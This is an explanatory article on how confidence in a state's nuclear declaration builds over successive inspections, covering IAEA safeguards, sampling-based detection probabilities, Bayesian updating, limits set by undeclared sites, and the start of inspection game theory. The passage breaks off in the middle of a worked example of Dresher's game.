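# Verifying a Nuclear Declaration Step by Step: How Confidence Builds over Successive Inspections and What Limits It

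## What a nuclear declaration contains and what inspectors have to confirm

Nuclear verification means checking a state's own account of its nuclear material, sites or weapons, called its *declaration*. Inspectors compare the declaration with what they can see, weigh and read in the records. For civil nuclear material, the inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose system of accounting, inspection and monitoring is called *safeguards*. For weapons, they have come from the other party to an arms control treaty. Inspectors do not see a whole country at once. They visit for a few days, leave and return, so confidence in a declaration has to build up over a series of partial inspections.

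### The material that matters

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to obtain, so safeguards concentrate on these materials. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants, which today usually use gas centrifuges, raise the share of uranium-235, and uranium with a share of 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

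The unit of concern is the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment before use in a weapon. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture and are not critical masses.

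The glossary also gives estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into finished metal components. It would take seven to ten days starting from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months if the material is still inside irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates determine how often inspectors visit. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) gives the resulting goals for detecting a diversion as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Less frequent visits might still uncover a diversion, but too late to give warning.

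### The agreement and the initial report

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to conclude a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the IAEA. These agreements follow the IAEA's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere, and the IAEA has the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all of that material. The stated objective is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson and colleagues point out that, because of this last phrase, inspectors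 do not have to show that missing material went into a bomb.

The state must first send the IAEA an *initial report* listing all the nuclear material subject to the agreement. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and it must reflect the situation on the last day of that month. Separately, the state describes each facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, and the route that material takes through it. The IAEA uses the initial report to build an inventory for the whole country. The state then reports changes to that inventory each month and provides a new balance after each physical stocktaking.

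The initial report is the opening balance of an account. Later reports record only changes, so anything omitted from the initial report is also missing from every later balance. A state that ran a reactor for ten years before the agreement lists the plutonium it holds at the time of the report, but not how much the reactor made. An inspector who doubts the opening figure has to reconstruct the reactor's production history from operating records and measurements.

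Safeguards on "all" nuclear material have some exceptions. They do not apply to material in mining or ore processing. The IAEA exempts small stocks at a state's request, for example up to one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the IAEA, though by 2020 no state had done so. A few countries do not file an initial report. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 13 states have an old protocol for holders of small quantities, which suspends both the reporting requirement and the IAEA's right to verify there. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for them.

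### What inspectors may do

A comprehensive agreement provides for three types of inspection. The *Additional Protocol*, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997, adds another type of visit.

| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection | Check the initial report and changes since; check imports and exports | Any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, points to nuclear material | One week; 24 hours for imports and exports |
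| Routine inspection | Compare reports with records; measure material; look into discrepancies | Agreed "strategic points" in each facility | 24 hours for plutonium and uranium enriched above 5 per cent, otherwise one week; some visits without notice |
| Special inspection | Settle doubts that the state's information and the routine visits leave open | Additional locations, in agreement with the state | As promptly as possible after consultation |
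| Complementary access (Additional Protocol) | Look for signs of undeclared material; resolve a question about the declaration | Other buildings on a site, mines, research and manufacturing locations | 24 hours; two hours on a site that inspectors are already visiting |

During an inspection, the team examines the accounts, counts items and takes its own measurements. It watches the operator draw samples and obtains duplicates for independent analysis. It also attaches seals to containers and, where the arrangements with the state allow, installs cameras. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has disturbed the material between visits. If a seal an inspector applied in March is intact in June, she can infer that nobody has opened the container and does not need to measure its contents again. The IAEA calls such an unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*.

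The model agreement also limits routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, so as not to hamper a country's nuclear industry. Each year, routine inspections of a reactor can take up to a sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days on site, and a facility with very little material can receive only one routine inspection. Ad hoc inspections start from places identified in the initial report, and routine inspections stay at agreed strategic points. Inspectors can visit a location the state has left off its lists only through a special inspection, which requires the state's agreement. If the state does not agree and the matter is urgent, the Board can call on it to comply, as it did unsuccessfully with North Korea in 1993.

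### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares one warehouse holding 400 drums of nuclear material. Inspectors can count the drums, match the serial numbers against the list, and weigh and analyse a random sample. If everything agrees, they have good grounds for calling the declaration *correct*, meaning that what it lists exists as described. The task is finite, since with enough time they could open every drum.

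Now suppose the state has a second warehouse, at the other end of the country, that it left off the list. The inspectors can return to the first one every month and find it in order each time. The declaration is still correct, but it is not *complete*, because it omits a warehouse it should include.

Inspectors do have some ways to check whether a declaration is complete. If the hidden drums passed through the first warehouse, its books may not balance. An invoice may show that the state bought more drums than it declared, or an analyst may notice a guarded building on a satellite image. But inspectors have no list of undeclared sites to work through. When they weigh 40 of the 400 drums, they know they have covered 10 percent, whereas after a month of looking for a second warehouse they can only estimate how likely they were to find one if it existed. Finding it would show that the declaration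 was incomplete, but failing to find one leaves some doubt however often they look.

For this reason the IAEA's glossary offers only "credible assurances" and states that absolute assurance is not possible. The glossary also divides the work under a comprehensive agreement into detecting the diversion of declared material, detecting undeclared production at declared sites, and detecting undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. Undeclared production falls between the two halves of the warehouse example because the building is declared but the plutonium made there is not. An operator might secretly put uranium targets into a reactor that the IAEA already inspects and remove them later with plutonium inside.

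### Why completeness gained its weight after 1991

According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA assumed in the 1970s that a state bent on making weapons would have secret plants. It expected to detect them when material moved between secret and declared plants, because material would go missing from a safeguarded facility or turn up there unexplained. A wholly separate secret programme would produce no such anomalies, and inspectors of the time had no method for finding one. Governments did not want them to search, either. According to a text of the period, "a kind of international police organization" roaming sovereign states was universally unacceptable. The working assumption was that other countries' intelligence services would spot a hidden programme and tell the IAEA.

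In 1991, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been running an undeclared nuclear programme, even though it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and regular inspections. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete as well as correct, and called it essential to assess the completeness of North Korea's initial report. It also reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material was under safeguards. The search for better tools then led to the Additional Protocol.

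Under a protocol the state reports on much more than its nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) lists what it adds: information on and access to every part of the fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste, access at short notice to all buildings on a nuclear site, information on fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and environmental sampling beyond declared locations, which can pick up traces of past nuclear work. The state also reports its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Inspectors are not allowed to check all this systematically. They choose places selectively or go where a question has arisen, so even here they check only part of what the state declares.

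It is disputed whether the IAEA needed the protocol to look for undeclared material at all. Rockwood, who had spent nearly three decades in the agency's legal office, argued in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) that it did not. The 1972 model refers to "all" nuclear material, and its drafters rejected a proposal that inspections "shall be concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". The Board also made its decisions of 1991 to 1993 before anyone had contemplated a protocol. On her account, the agency had focused on declared sites out of habit, not because the law required it, and the protocol gave it better means to carry out a duty it already had.

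By contrast, *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014) argues that this reading broke with the common understanding among states and IAEA officials before the Gulf War. It cites the IAEA's official history, which says that European delegations to the 1970–71 negotiations succeeded in limiting inspectors' access.

The two sides hardly differ about how inspectors behaved before 1991. The rejected proposal is strong evidence for Rockwood's view of the duty itself, since the drafters considered a narrower rule and declined it. The critics have a better point about access. The same text covers all material, but ordinarily it gives inspectors access only to places identified through the state's own reports. If a state has a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, the IAEA therefore has few means of confirming that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In mid-2025,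 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had a protocol in force. The IAEA considers its yearly "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. Where the protocol is missing, its finding covers only declared material.

### Declarations of weapons, and the reluctance to make them

Nuclear-armed states also make declarations to each other about their weapons. So far these have mainly covered missiles, bombers and other delivery systems. Shorter-range, non-strategic warheads have stayed outside formal verification, a gap that *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) aims to fill. A treaty that capped all warheads would have to begin with a baseline declaration of how many each side has. Glaser and Philippe (2017) write in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead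 Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* that inspectors would again have to confirm that the declaration is correct and complete, and that most states are reluctant to provide one.

States are reluctant to make a full declaration because a complete list of warheads, storage sites and production plants, with their locations, is also a list of targets. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) trace some stalled negotiations to the fear of handing over militarily significant information too early. American officials insisted that North Korea disclose its weapons, production facilities and missiles in writing at the start of any disarmament process. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Kim Jong Un refused to do so without a peace treaty, arguing that it would amount to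 giving an enemy a list of targets. Talks in Pyongyang in July 2018 broke down over what the regime called a "gangster-like demand", Good Morning America reported.

A refusal of this kind is weak evidence of dishonesty, because an honest state still has to protect its arsenal from enemies, and its treaty partner may be one of them. Disclosure in stages reduces the risk to the arsenal but weakens verification, because a state that reveals its sites a few at a time can see where inspectors go and what they find, then revise the part of its declaration it has not yet revealed. Requiring the full declaration on the first day prevents this, but the state may never sign.

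Inspectors face much the same problem whether the declaration lists drums of uranium oxide or warheads. They have a list they did not write, access that the state has partly negotiated, and a limited number of visits. They need to know how much doubt each further inspection removes, and when further inspections stop removing any.

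## Probability: what a series of clean inspections shows

A *clean inspection* is one that finds nothing inconsistent with the declaration. Its value as evidence depends on how likely a cheating state was to fail it. If inspectors check two of 400 buildings and find nothing, nearly any cheating state would have passed too. The first step is therefore to calculate the *detection probability*, the chance that a given plan of visits finds a violation if there is one.

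### The chance of finding at least one violation

Suppose a declaration lists N sites, and n of them are in violation, for example because they hold undeclared plutonium. Inspectors pick m sites at random and visit each once. Assume for now that they always recognise a violation at a site they visit.

The inspectors find nothing only if all n violating sites are among the N − m sites they skip. They skip any given violating site with probability (N − m)/N. If they have skipped that one, the other N − 1 sites include N − m − 1 skipped ones, so they skip the next violating site with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing through all n sites and subtracting the product from one gives the detection probability P:

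P = 1 − (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If two of ten sites have violations and inspectors visit three sites at random, they miss both violations with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 47 per cent, and find at least one with probability 53 per cent.

Real inspectors overlook things. Let p be the probability that they recognise a violation at a violating site they visit. The exact calculation now has to average over j, the number of violating sites that happen to fall in the sample:

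P = 1 − Σ Pr(j) × (1 − p)^j, where Pr(j) = C(n, j) × C(N − n, m − j) / C(N, m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the sum is over every possible j. Pr(j) is the hypergeometric distribution.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. A violating site can escape because the inspectors never go there, which has probability 1 − m/N, or because they go and miss what is there, which has probability (m/N)(1 − p). These add up to 1 − mp/N. If the n sites escaped independently of one another, the chance that all of them escaped would be this figure multiplied by itself n times, so

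P ≈ 1 − (1 − mp/N)^n

The true detection probability is slightly higher than the shortcut gives, because inspectors never visit the same site twice and the sites are therefore not quite independent. In the ten-site example the shortcut gives 51 per cent instead of 53, and the gap shrinks as the list gets longer. In the shortcut, more visits can make up for less skill, because the result depends on the two only through their product, mp. Forty-eight visits by inspectors who recognise half of what they see give about the same detection probability as 40 visits by inspectors who recognise 60 per cent.

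### The Asan Institute's study of North Korea

The fullest worked application is *Exploring Possibilities* (Kim and Ham 2018), from the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. When a denuclearisation deal with North Korea looked possible, Kim and Ham asked how many visits inspectors would need to have a 90 per cent chance, a threshold they called "quite arbitrary", of catching the country cheating. They counted one violation as enough, since it would show that the declaration was false.

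They assumed that inspectors would reach only a limited number of sites, chosen at random, and that every site on the list was equally likely to be in violation. They reasoned that there was no good ground for favouring some sites, because intelligence on North Korea is poor and each side would be trying to outguess the other. If inspectors did have reason to suspect a particular place, their real chances would be better than the calculated ones, so the results are a baseline. For most of the study they set p at 0.9, though they admitted that they did not know a realistic average.

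They used two methods. The analytical one is the exact formula above, which they took from a 1968 textbook on the mathematics of arms control. They believed that it held only when there were no more visits than violating sites. This had limited their earlier brief, *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Nuclear Inspection in North Korea* (2018), to small inspections. With 20 violating buildings among 400, they could calculate results for at most 20 visits, which gave a 61 per cent chance of detecting at least one violation at p = 0.9.

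To get past that limit, they used Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability by running the situation many times on a computer. In each run, the program scatters n violations over N sites, draws m sites at random, and counts each violation in the draw as detected with probability p. The estimate of P is the share of 1,000 runs with at least one detection. For 100 sites, 5 violations, 20 visits and p = 0.9, the simulation gave 63.6 per cent, compared with 63.7 from the exact formula and 62.9 from the shortcut.

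The limit was unnecessary, because the exact formula works for any number of visits if one counts the number of ways to choose six violating sites from five as zero. IAEA statisticians follow this convention. The simulations still gave the right numbers, which match those from the exact formula.

Their main example was the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, which they assumed had 400 buildings. If 5 of them are in violation and p is 0.9, 164 visits give a detection probability of 90.1 per cent. The shortcut can be checked by hand: 164 × 0.9 / 400 is 0.369, 1 − 0.369 is 0.631, and 0.631 to the fifth power is 0.10. With 10 violating buildings, 91 visits are enough, and with 20, only 48. If only one building is in violation, inspectors have to enter all 400 to reach 90 per cent, and they could not reach it if p were below 0.9.

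Kim and Ham doubted that North Korea would hide anything at such a well-known place, so they repeated the exercise on longer lists. One listed 57 nuclear sites and another 159 sites for weapons of mass destruction and missiles, both from a 2014 count by the RAND Corporation. The longest covered the country's underground facilities, which a specialist on its military estimated at between 11,000 and 14,000. The table gives the visits needed for 90 per cent detection at p = 0.9, with the share of the list in brackets. A dash marks a case they did not report.

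| Sites on the list | 2 in violation | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 44 (77%) | 34 (60%) | 23 (40%) | – | – |
| 159 | 121 (76%) | 95 (60%) | 65 (41%) | – | – |
| 400 | – | – | 164 (41%) | 91 (23%) | 48 (12%) |
| 11,000 | 8,356 (76%) | 6,550 (60%) | 4,508 (41%) | 2,512 (23%) | 1,330 (12%) |
| 14,000 | – | – | 5,735 (41%) | 3,202 (23%) | 1,692 (12%) |

Kim and Ham chose ten violating sites as a realistic case because estimates at the time gave North Korea 10 to 20 assembled weapons. For ten sites among 14,000, their summary gives about 3,206 visits, while their simulation reached the threshold at 3,202. The larger figure is 22.9 per cent of 14,000, the rounded share in their table. The shortcut gives 3,200. The IAEA had some 300 inspectors, so each would have had to visit about 11 sites, many of them requiring only a short stop in an empty tunnel. They judged this daunting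 but perhaps not impossible if the North Koreans did not obstruct access.

### Why the share depends on the number of violations

Reading down any column of the table, the share of the list that inspectors must visit hardly changes, although the list grows from 57 sites to 14,000. Solving the shortcut for m/N shows why:

m/N ≈ (1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)) / p

N does not appear on the right-hand side because a violating site's chance of being inspected depends on the fraction of the list that inspectors cover. With n such sites, inspectors have n chances to find one, so the fraction they must cover falls from the whole list when there is one violation to an eighth when there are 20. The same is true of random sampling in general. According to *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a paper on auditing confidential data, an audit of one item in ten catches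 a batch with fifty bad items more than 99 per cent of the time, but a batch with one bad item only 10 per cent of the time.

Opinion polls are different because they estimate a percentage, so a thousand respondents serve about as well for a large country as for a small one. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010), a Sandia National Laboratories report on testing American nuclear weapons, calculated how many weapons must be tested without a failure to be 90 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent are defective. The answer is 37 out of 100, but only 45 out of 2,131 or any larger number. Five per cent of a bigger stockpile is more weapons, so there are more defective ones to find. By contrast, a state that wants to hide ten warheads has ten to hide whether it owns a hundred tunnels or fourteen thousand, so extra tunnels only add places where inspectors will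 find nothing.

The exact formula is worth using for short lists. Darby also examined another Sandia method that put the sample at 32 out of 100 instead of 37. If 5 of the 100 weapons are defective, a sample of 32 includes at least one of them only 86 per cent of the time. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, found that some of the approximations used in audits of American nuclear material make auditors do needless work, while others leave them with less assurance than they think they have.

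### When the violator chooses n

The Asan study treats n as an unknown that intelligence might estimate. For declared material, the IAEA instead assumes the violator picks the n that suits it best. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The agency fixes the amount a diverter would want, usually one significant quantity. It then calculates the detection probability for each number of containers the missing material could have come from, and reports the lowest.

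In one of their examples, an enrichment plant holds 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235, and the diverter wants 75 kg. If the diverter takes 37.5 kg from each of two cylinders, inspectors would recognise the loss at once in either cylinder, but they will probably not pick one of the two. If the diverter takes 150 grams from every cylinder, inspectors are certain to pick a defective one, but the loss is only a quarter of one per cent, which most instruments cannot detect. The IAEA's rule treats a cylinder as defective when the measured value is more than three standard deviations of the instrument below the declared value. Spreading the same diversion over more cylinders therefore makes inspectors more likely to pick a defective one but less likely to recognise it as defective.

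The plant in the example also has 700 cylinders of depleted uranium and 600 of natural uranium, and a diverter can combine material from all three kinds. The diverter's best plan is to empty one enriched cylinder almost completely, which supplies four fifths of a significant quantity, and take the rest from depleted uranium. The inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8 per cent chance of picking the nearly empty one. Over the whole plant, the detection probability is 11.2 per cent. Bevill and colleagues invented these figures but describe them as representative of real calculations. The figures cover a single round of measurements, without the seals and cameras that inspectors also rely on.

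### From detection to belief

These percentages give the probability of catching a state that cheats, not the probability that a state is honest. A plan with 90 per cent detection catches nine cheats out of ten. The probability of cheating after a clean result also depends on how likely cheating was before the inspection, and Bayes' rule combines the two.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 200 states in the same position are cheating. Inspectors check all 200 under a plan that has a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating, and they catch 90 of the cheats. Of the 110 states with a clean result, 10 are cheating, so a clean result lowers the probability of cheating from 50 per cent to 10/110, or about 9 per cent.

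The same rule is easier to reuse in terms of odds, the probability of cheating divided by the probability of honesty. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction*, written for intelligence analysts, states that the revised odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the state is cheating divided by its probability if the state is honest. If we ignore false alarms, an honest state always passes, while a cheating state passes with probability 1 − P. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of cheating by 1 − P, which means dividing them by ten if the plan has a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating. Someone who first thought cheating 10 per cent likely would now think it about 1 per cent likely, and someone who started at 90 per cent would end at 47 per cent.

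Two governments can accept every detail of the same inspection and still disagree about what it has shown, because they start with different prior probabilities. The prior is the weak point of the method. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which applies Bayesian models to arms control inspections, acknowledges that data for setting the probabilities are hard to find. But anyone who concludes from a clean inspection that the state is probably honest has used a prior, even without stating it. Dixon (1982), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Evaluation of Nuclear Material Safeguards Activities*, proposed that inspectors use Bayes' rule to report how probable each possible amount of missing material is, instead of just whether any is missing.

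A poorly chosen prior can make good evidence look weak. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) studied how inspection spacecraft could check the 7,852 working Starlink satellites for nuclear weapons, which the treaty bans from orbit. If the spacecraft inspect a random tenth of the satellites and recognise a warhead 90 per cent of the time, they have a 37 per cent chance of catching a violator with five warheads. If they find nothing, Huber puts the probability that there are no more than five warheads at only 43 per cent. By the same formula, the probability that there are none is about 9 per cent.

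These figures are so low because Huber's prior gives equal probability to every number of warheads from zero to 7,852, which would mean one on every satellite. Before the campaign, the probability of a clean constellation is therefore only about one in 7,853. Someone who instead began with even odds between no warheads and five would put the probability of five at about 38 per cent after a clean campaign. Huber considers the 37 per cent risk of discovery the more useful number because it may be enough to deter a violator. The next section uses game theory to examine whether it would.

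### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

A plan designed for a 90 per cent chance of detection achieves it only if n, N and p match the planners' assumptions. The plan of 164 visits at Yongbyon assumes 5 violating buildings among 400 and inspectors with p = 0.9. The following table changes one assumption at a time. The last column is calculated from even odds before the inspections.

| What is actually the case | Detection probability | Probability of cheating after a clean result |
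|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 90% | 9% |
| Only 2 buildings are in violation | 60% | 28% |
| Only 1 building is in violation | 37% | 39% |
| Inspectors recognise half of the violations they visit | 68% | 24% |
| The complex has 663 buildings | 72% | 22% |

The last row is plausible, since newspapers gave the number of buildings at Yongbyon as anything from 390 to 663. Kim and Ham list fatigue, expertise and the number of inspectors among the influences on p, and none of these is easy to measure in advance. But the biggest drops in the table come from changes in n, which the state controls and wants to keep small. Kim and Ham note, however, that although putting all the warheads in one tunnel minimises the risk that inspectors find any, inspectors who find the tunnel will find them all.

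If planners assume n is 5 when it is 1, they will think they have reduced the probability of cheating to 9 per cent when it is still 39 per cent. They cannot detect the mistake from the inspection, because the result is clean either way. It is safer to quote the detection probability for several values of n, as the Asan tables do, than to give one figure based on a guess.

### Successive rounds, and the floor

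Each clean round of inspections further lowers the odds of cheating, but the gain in detection probability shrinks. Suppose again that 5 buildings out of 400 are in violation and p is 0.9. The first 40 visits give a detection probability of 38 per cent. The next 40 add 25 percentage points, the 40 after that add 16, and the fifth batch adds only 6. Later visits are as thorough as earlier ones, but they add less because a cheat with several hiding places has usually been caught at one of them by then, so fewer undetected cheats remain.

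How quickly confidence builds over successive rounds depends on whether the state can move material between them. If it can, a building that was empty in March may be in use by June, so inspectors have to draw each round's sample from the whole list. Five rounds of 58 visits would then give a state with 5 violating buildings about a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection. If seals and cameras have preserved continuity of knowledge, inspectors can cross off the buildings they have visited and go on to new ones, and the same 290 visits leave the state a chance of about 0.5 per cent.

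The calculations so far assume that anything the state might hide is at one of the N sites on the list. Kim and Ham acknowledge that their model excludes sites the inspectors don't know about and sites the state refuses to open. In their earlier brief, they argued that if the state refuses access, inspections should stop and sanctions should remain.

The outcome changes if the illustration includes such sites. Of the 200 states, 100 are still honest, but 50 now hide material at a listed site and 50 at an unlisted one. If inspectors check every listed site perfectly, they catch the first 50 cheats. Of the 150 states that pass, 50 are cheating. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a state is cheating from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, and more inspections of listed sites cannot lower it further.

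Further clean visits to listed sites cannot bring the probability below that 33 per cent. A visit changes the odds only if its result would tend to differ between an honest state and a cheating one. A state whose only violation is off the list passes every check of the list, as an honest state does. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore one, and a clean inspection leaves their relative odds unchanged, as if no inspection had taken place. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a mathematical model of an auditor and a firm, contains the simplest case of this rule. When no audit takes place, belief in the firm's honesty does not change, because the absence of an audit is equally likely whether or not the firm is honest.

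If h is the prior probability that the state is honest and s the prior probability that it is hiding something only at places off the list, the floor on the probability of a violation is s/(h + s). The next table compares this case with one where all hiding places are on the list. Each round has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation on the list, and both columns start at even odds that the state is honest.

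| Clean rounds so far | Probability of cheating if any hiding place must be on the list | Probability of cheating if half the suspicion concerns sites off the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 43% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 36% |
| 4 | 6% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 33% |

Both columns fall at first and are hard to tell apart after one or two rounds. By the fifth round, the middle column is close to zero, while the right-hand one has almost stopped falling. Half of the suspicion initially concerned sites on the list, but after five rounds nearly all of it concerns places where nobody has looked. More inspections of the same kind do not reduce this remaining uncertainty.

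The floor depends on the prior, and the 25 per cent for sites off the list was an invented figure. With a 5 per cent prior for secret sites and 50 per cent for honesty, the floor is 9 per cent. Weissenberger (1991) similarly split the prior in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, modelling a state that did not know whether its treaty partner would comply regardless, violate regardless, or comply only for fear of detection. He assigned a probability to each because verification works differently on each.

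To lower the floor, inspectors need checks that a state with a secret site is less likely to pass than an honest one. Suppose they already have a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating at listed sites, which in the illustration leaves the probability of cheating at 35 per cent. Perfecting those checks would lower it to 33 per cent. Adding a search with a 40 per cent chance of finding a secret site instead would lower it to 26 per cent. Even a rather poor search for secret sites is therefore worth more than the last improvements to already good checks of listed sites.

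Such searches rely on information from outside the declaration. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes one source, voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. According to the US National Academies, satellites can easily identify purpose-built bunkers for nuclear weapons, and inspectors would ask to see any that were missing from the declaration. But a state that meant to cheat would probably hide weapons in a building that gave few signs of its contents.

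As with the undeclared warehouse, inspectors can only estimate the number that should replace the 40 per cent. The IAEA is working on this problem, and *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Arno, 2022) describes an agency project to standardise how it assesses a state's technical ability to build secret facilities. Any target that results will rest more on judgement than the sampling figures do.

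Inspectors can also create a floor by accident if they never visit some listed buildings, because those buildings then count in the calculation as if they were not on the list. When visits are limited, it makes sense to go more often to suspicious places, but *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013), a study of security screening, warns against excluding any item that could be the target. A floor can even rise if the state reveals its list in stages and can still move things to places it has not yet declared. Cryptographic commitments address this problem.

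### Misses that share a cause

Both the formula and the Asan simulation assume that each failure to notice a violation is independent of the others. In the simulation, inspectors have a 90 percent chance of noticing the violation each time they enter a violating building, regardless of what they missed earlier. On this assumption, three visits to the same violating building would all miss the violation only one time in a thousand.

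Inspectors often miss a violation for a reason that still applies on the next visit. Suppose p = 0.9 means that nine concealment methods out of ten are obvious to the inspectors and the tenth is invisible to them, and that the state uses one method throughout. Three visits to a building then find the violation with probability 0.9, the same as one visit. For the 5 violating buildings at Yongbyon, 164 visits give 84 per cent, compared with 90 in the coin-tossing model, and all 400 visits give 90 per cent, compared with 99.999. With even prior odds, the probability of cheating never falls below about 9 per cent, even if every hiding place is on the list. This floor is mathematically the same as the earlier one, because a state that uses the invisible method passes every inspection that an honest state passes.

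*Inventory Sampling*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, gives trainees a case of this kind. A store holds 100 containers. An insider has taken 100 grams of material from one of them and defeated its tamper-indicating seal, so that it looks normal. The staff check the serial number, seal and location of every container but measure nothing. The trainees must work out how many such inventories it takes to reach a 99 per cent chance of finding the loss. No number is enough, because the probability of detection is zero whether the staff check all 100 containers once or fifty times.

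In the next version, the staff also weigh a random sample. They now have a chance of detecting the loss, and that chance grows with each inventory until the insider replaces the missing 100 grams with 100 grams of something inert. The weight is then correct, so weighing can no longer reveal the loss, and only a measurement of the material itself will find the substitution. All the progress in the exercise comes from adding different kinds of checks, because repeating one that the insider has already beaten achieves nothing.

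Instruments have the same weakness. Averaging 100 readings cuts an instrument's random error to a tenth, because that error varies from one reading to the next. A systematic error is the same in every reading, so if a scale reads 2 per cent high, the average will also be 2 per cent high. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, describe a sampling method, consistent with the IAEA's, that treats measurement errors as systematic and so assumes that averaging does not reduce them. They call the assumption that errors are random "less conservative". Bevill and colleagues assumed random errors in the formula behind the enrichment plant example, so a bias common to all the measurements would make their detection probabilities too high.

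Lu and colleagues also show why the IAEA measures the same stock at several levels of precision. An instrument cannot detect defects smaller than about one standard deviation of its measurements, however many items the inspectors measure. The inspectors therefore take a large sample with a rough instrument to catch big losses and smaller samples with more precise ones to catch small losses. In the enrichment plant, they would measure 25 of the enriched cylinders with a standard deviation of 15 per cent, 12 with one of 2 per cent, and 7 with one of 0.1 per cent. If they used only the rough instrument, they would have almost no chance of detecting a small loss from every cylinder.

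## Game theory: inspections against a state that plans around them

The detection probabilities in the last section assume that violations are scattered at random over a list of sites, but a government that cheats picks the place and the date, and it can watch how the inspectors work. If they always come in the first week of the month, it can move material in the second. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, starts from the difficulty that the state may tamper with the population that inspectors sample.

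Game theory models a state that plans around inspections by having each side choose its best plan, knowing that the other is doing the same. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an *inspection game* as a model in which an inspector checks whether a party keeps a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side would gain by changing its plan alone. Auditors, insurers and environmental regulators have the same problem, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the models built for them.

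### Dresher's game

In Dresher's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer series of occasions, such as items coming off an assembly line under a limit on arms production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests. On each occasion the inspector decides whether to inspect, and the state, which can count the inspections already used, decides whether to violate. The state violates at most once, and the inspector catches it only by inspecting on that occasion.

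The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an uncaught one and 0 if there is none, and the state scores the opposite. It is easiest to start from the second period. If the inspector has already used her visit, the state can violate safely, and she scores −1. If she still has it, she will use it, so the state complies and she scores 0. That settles all four outcomes of the first period:

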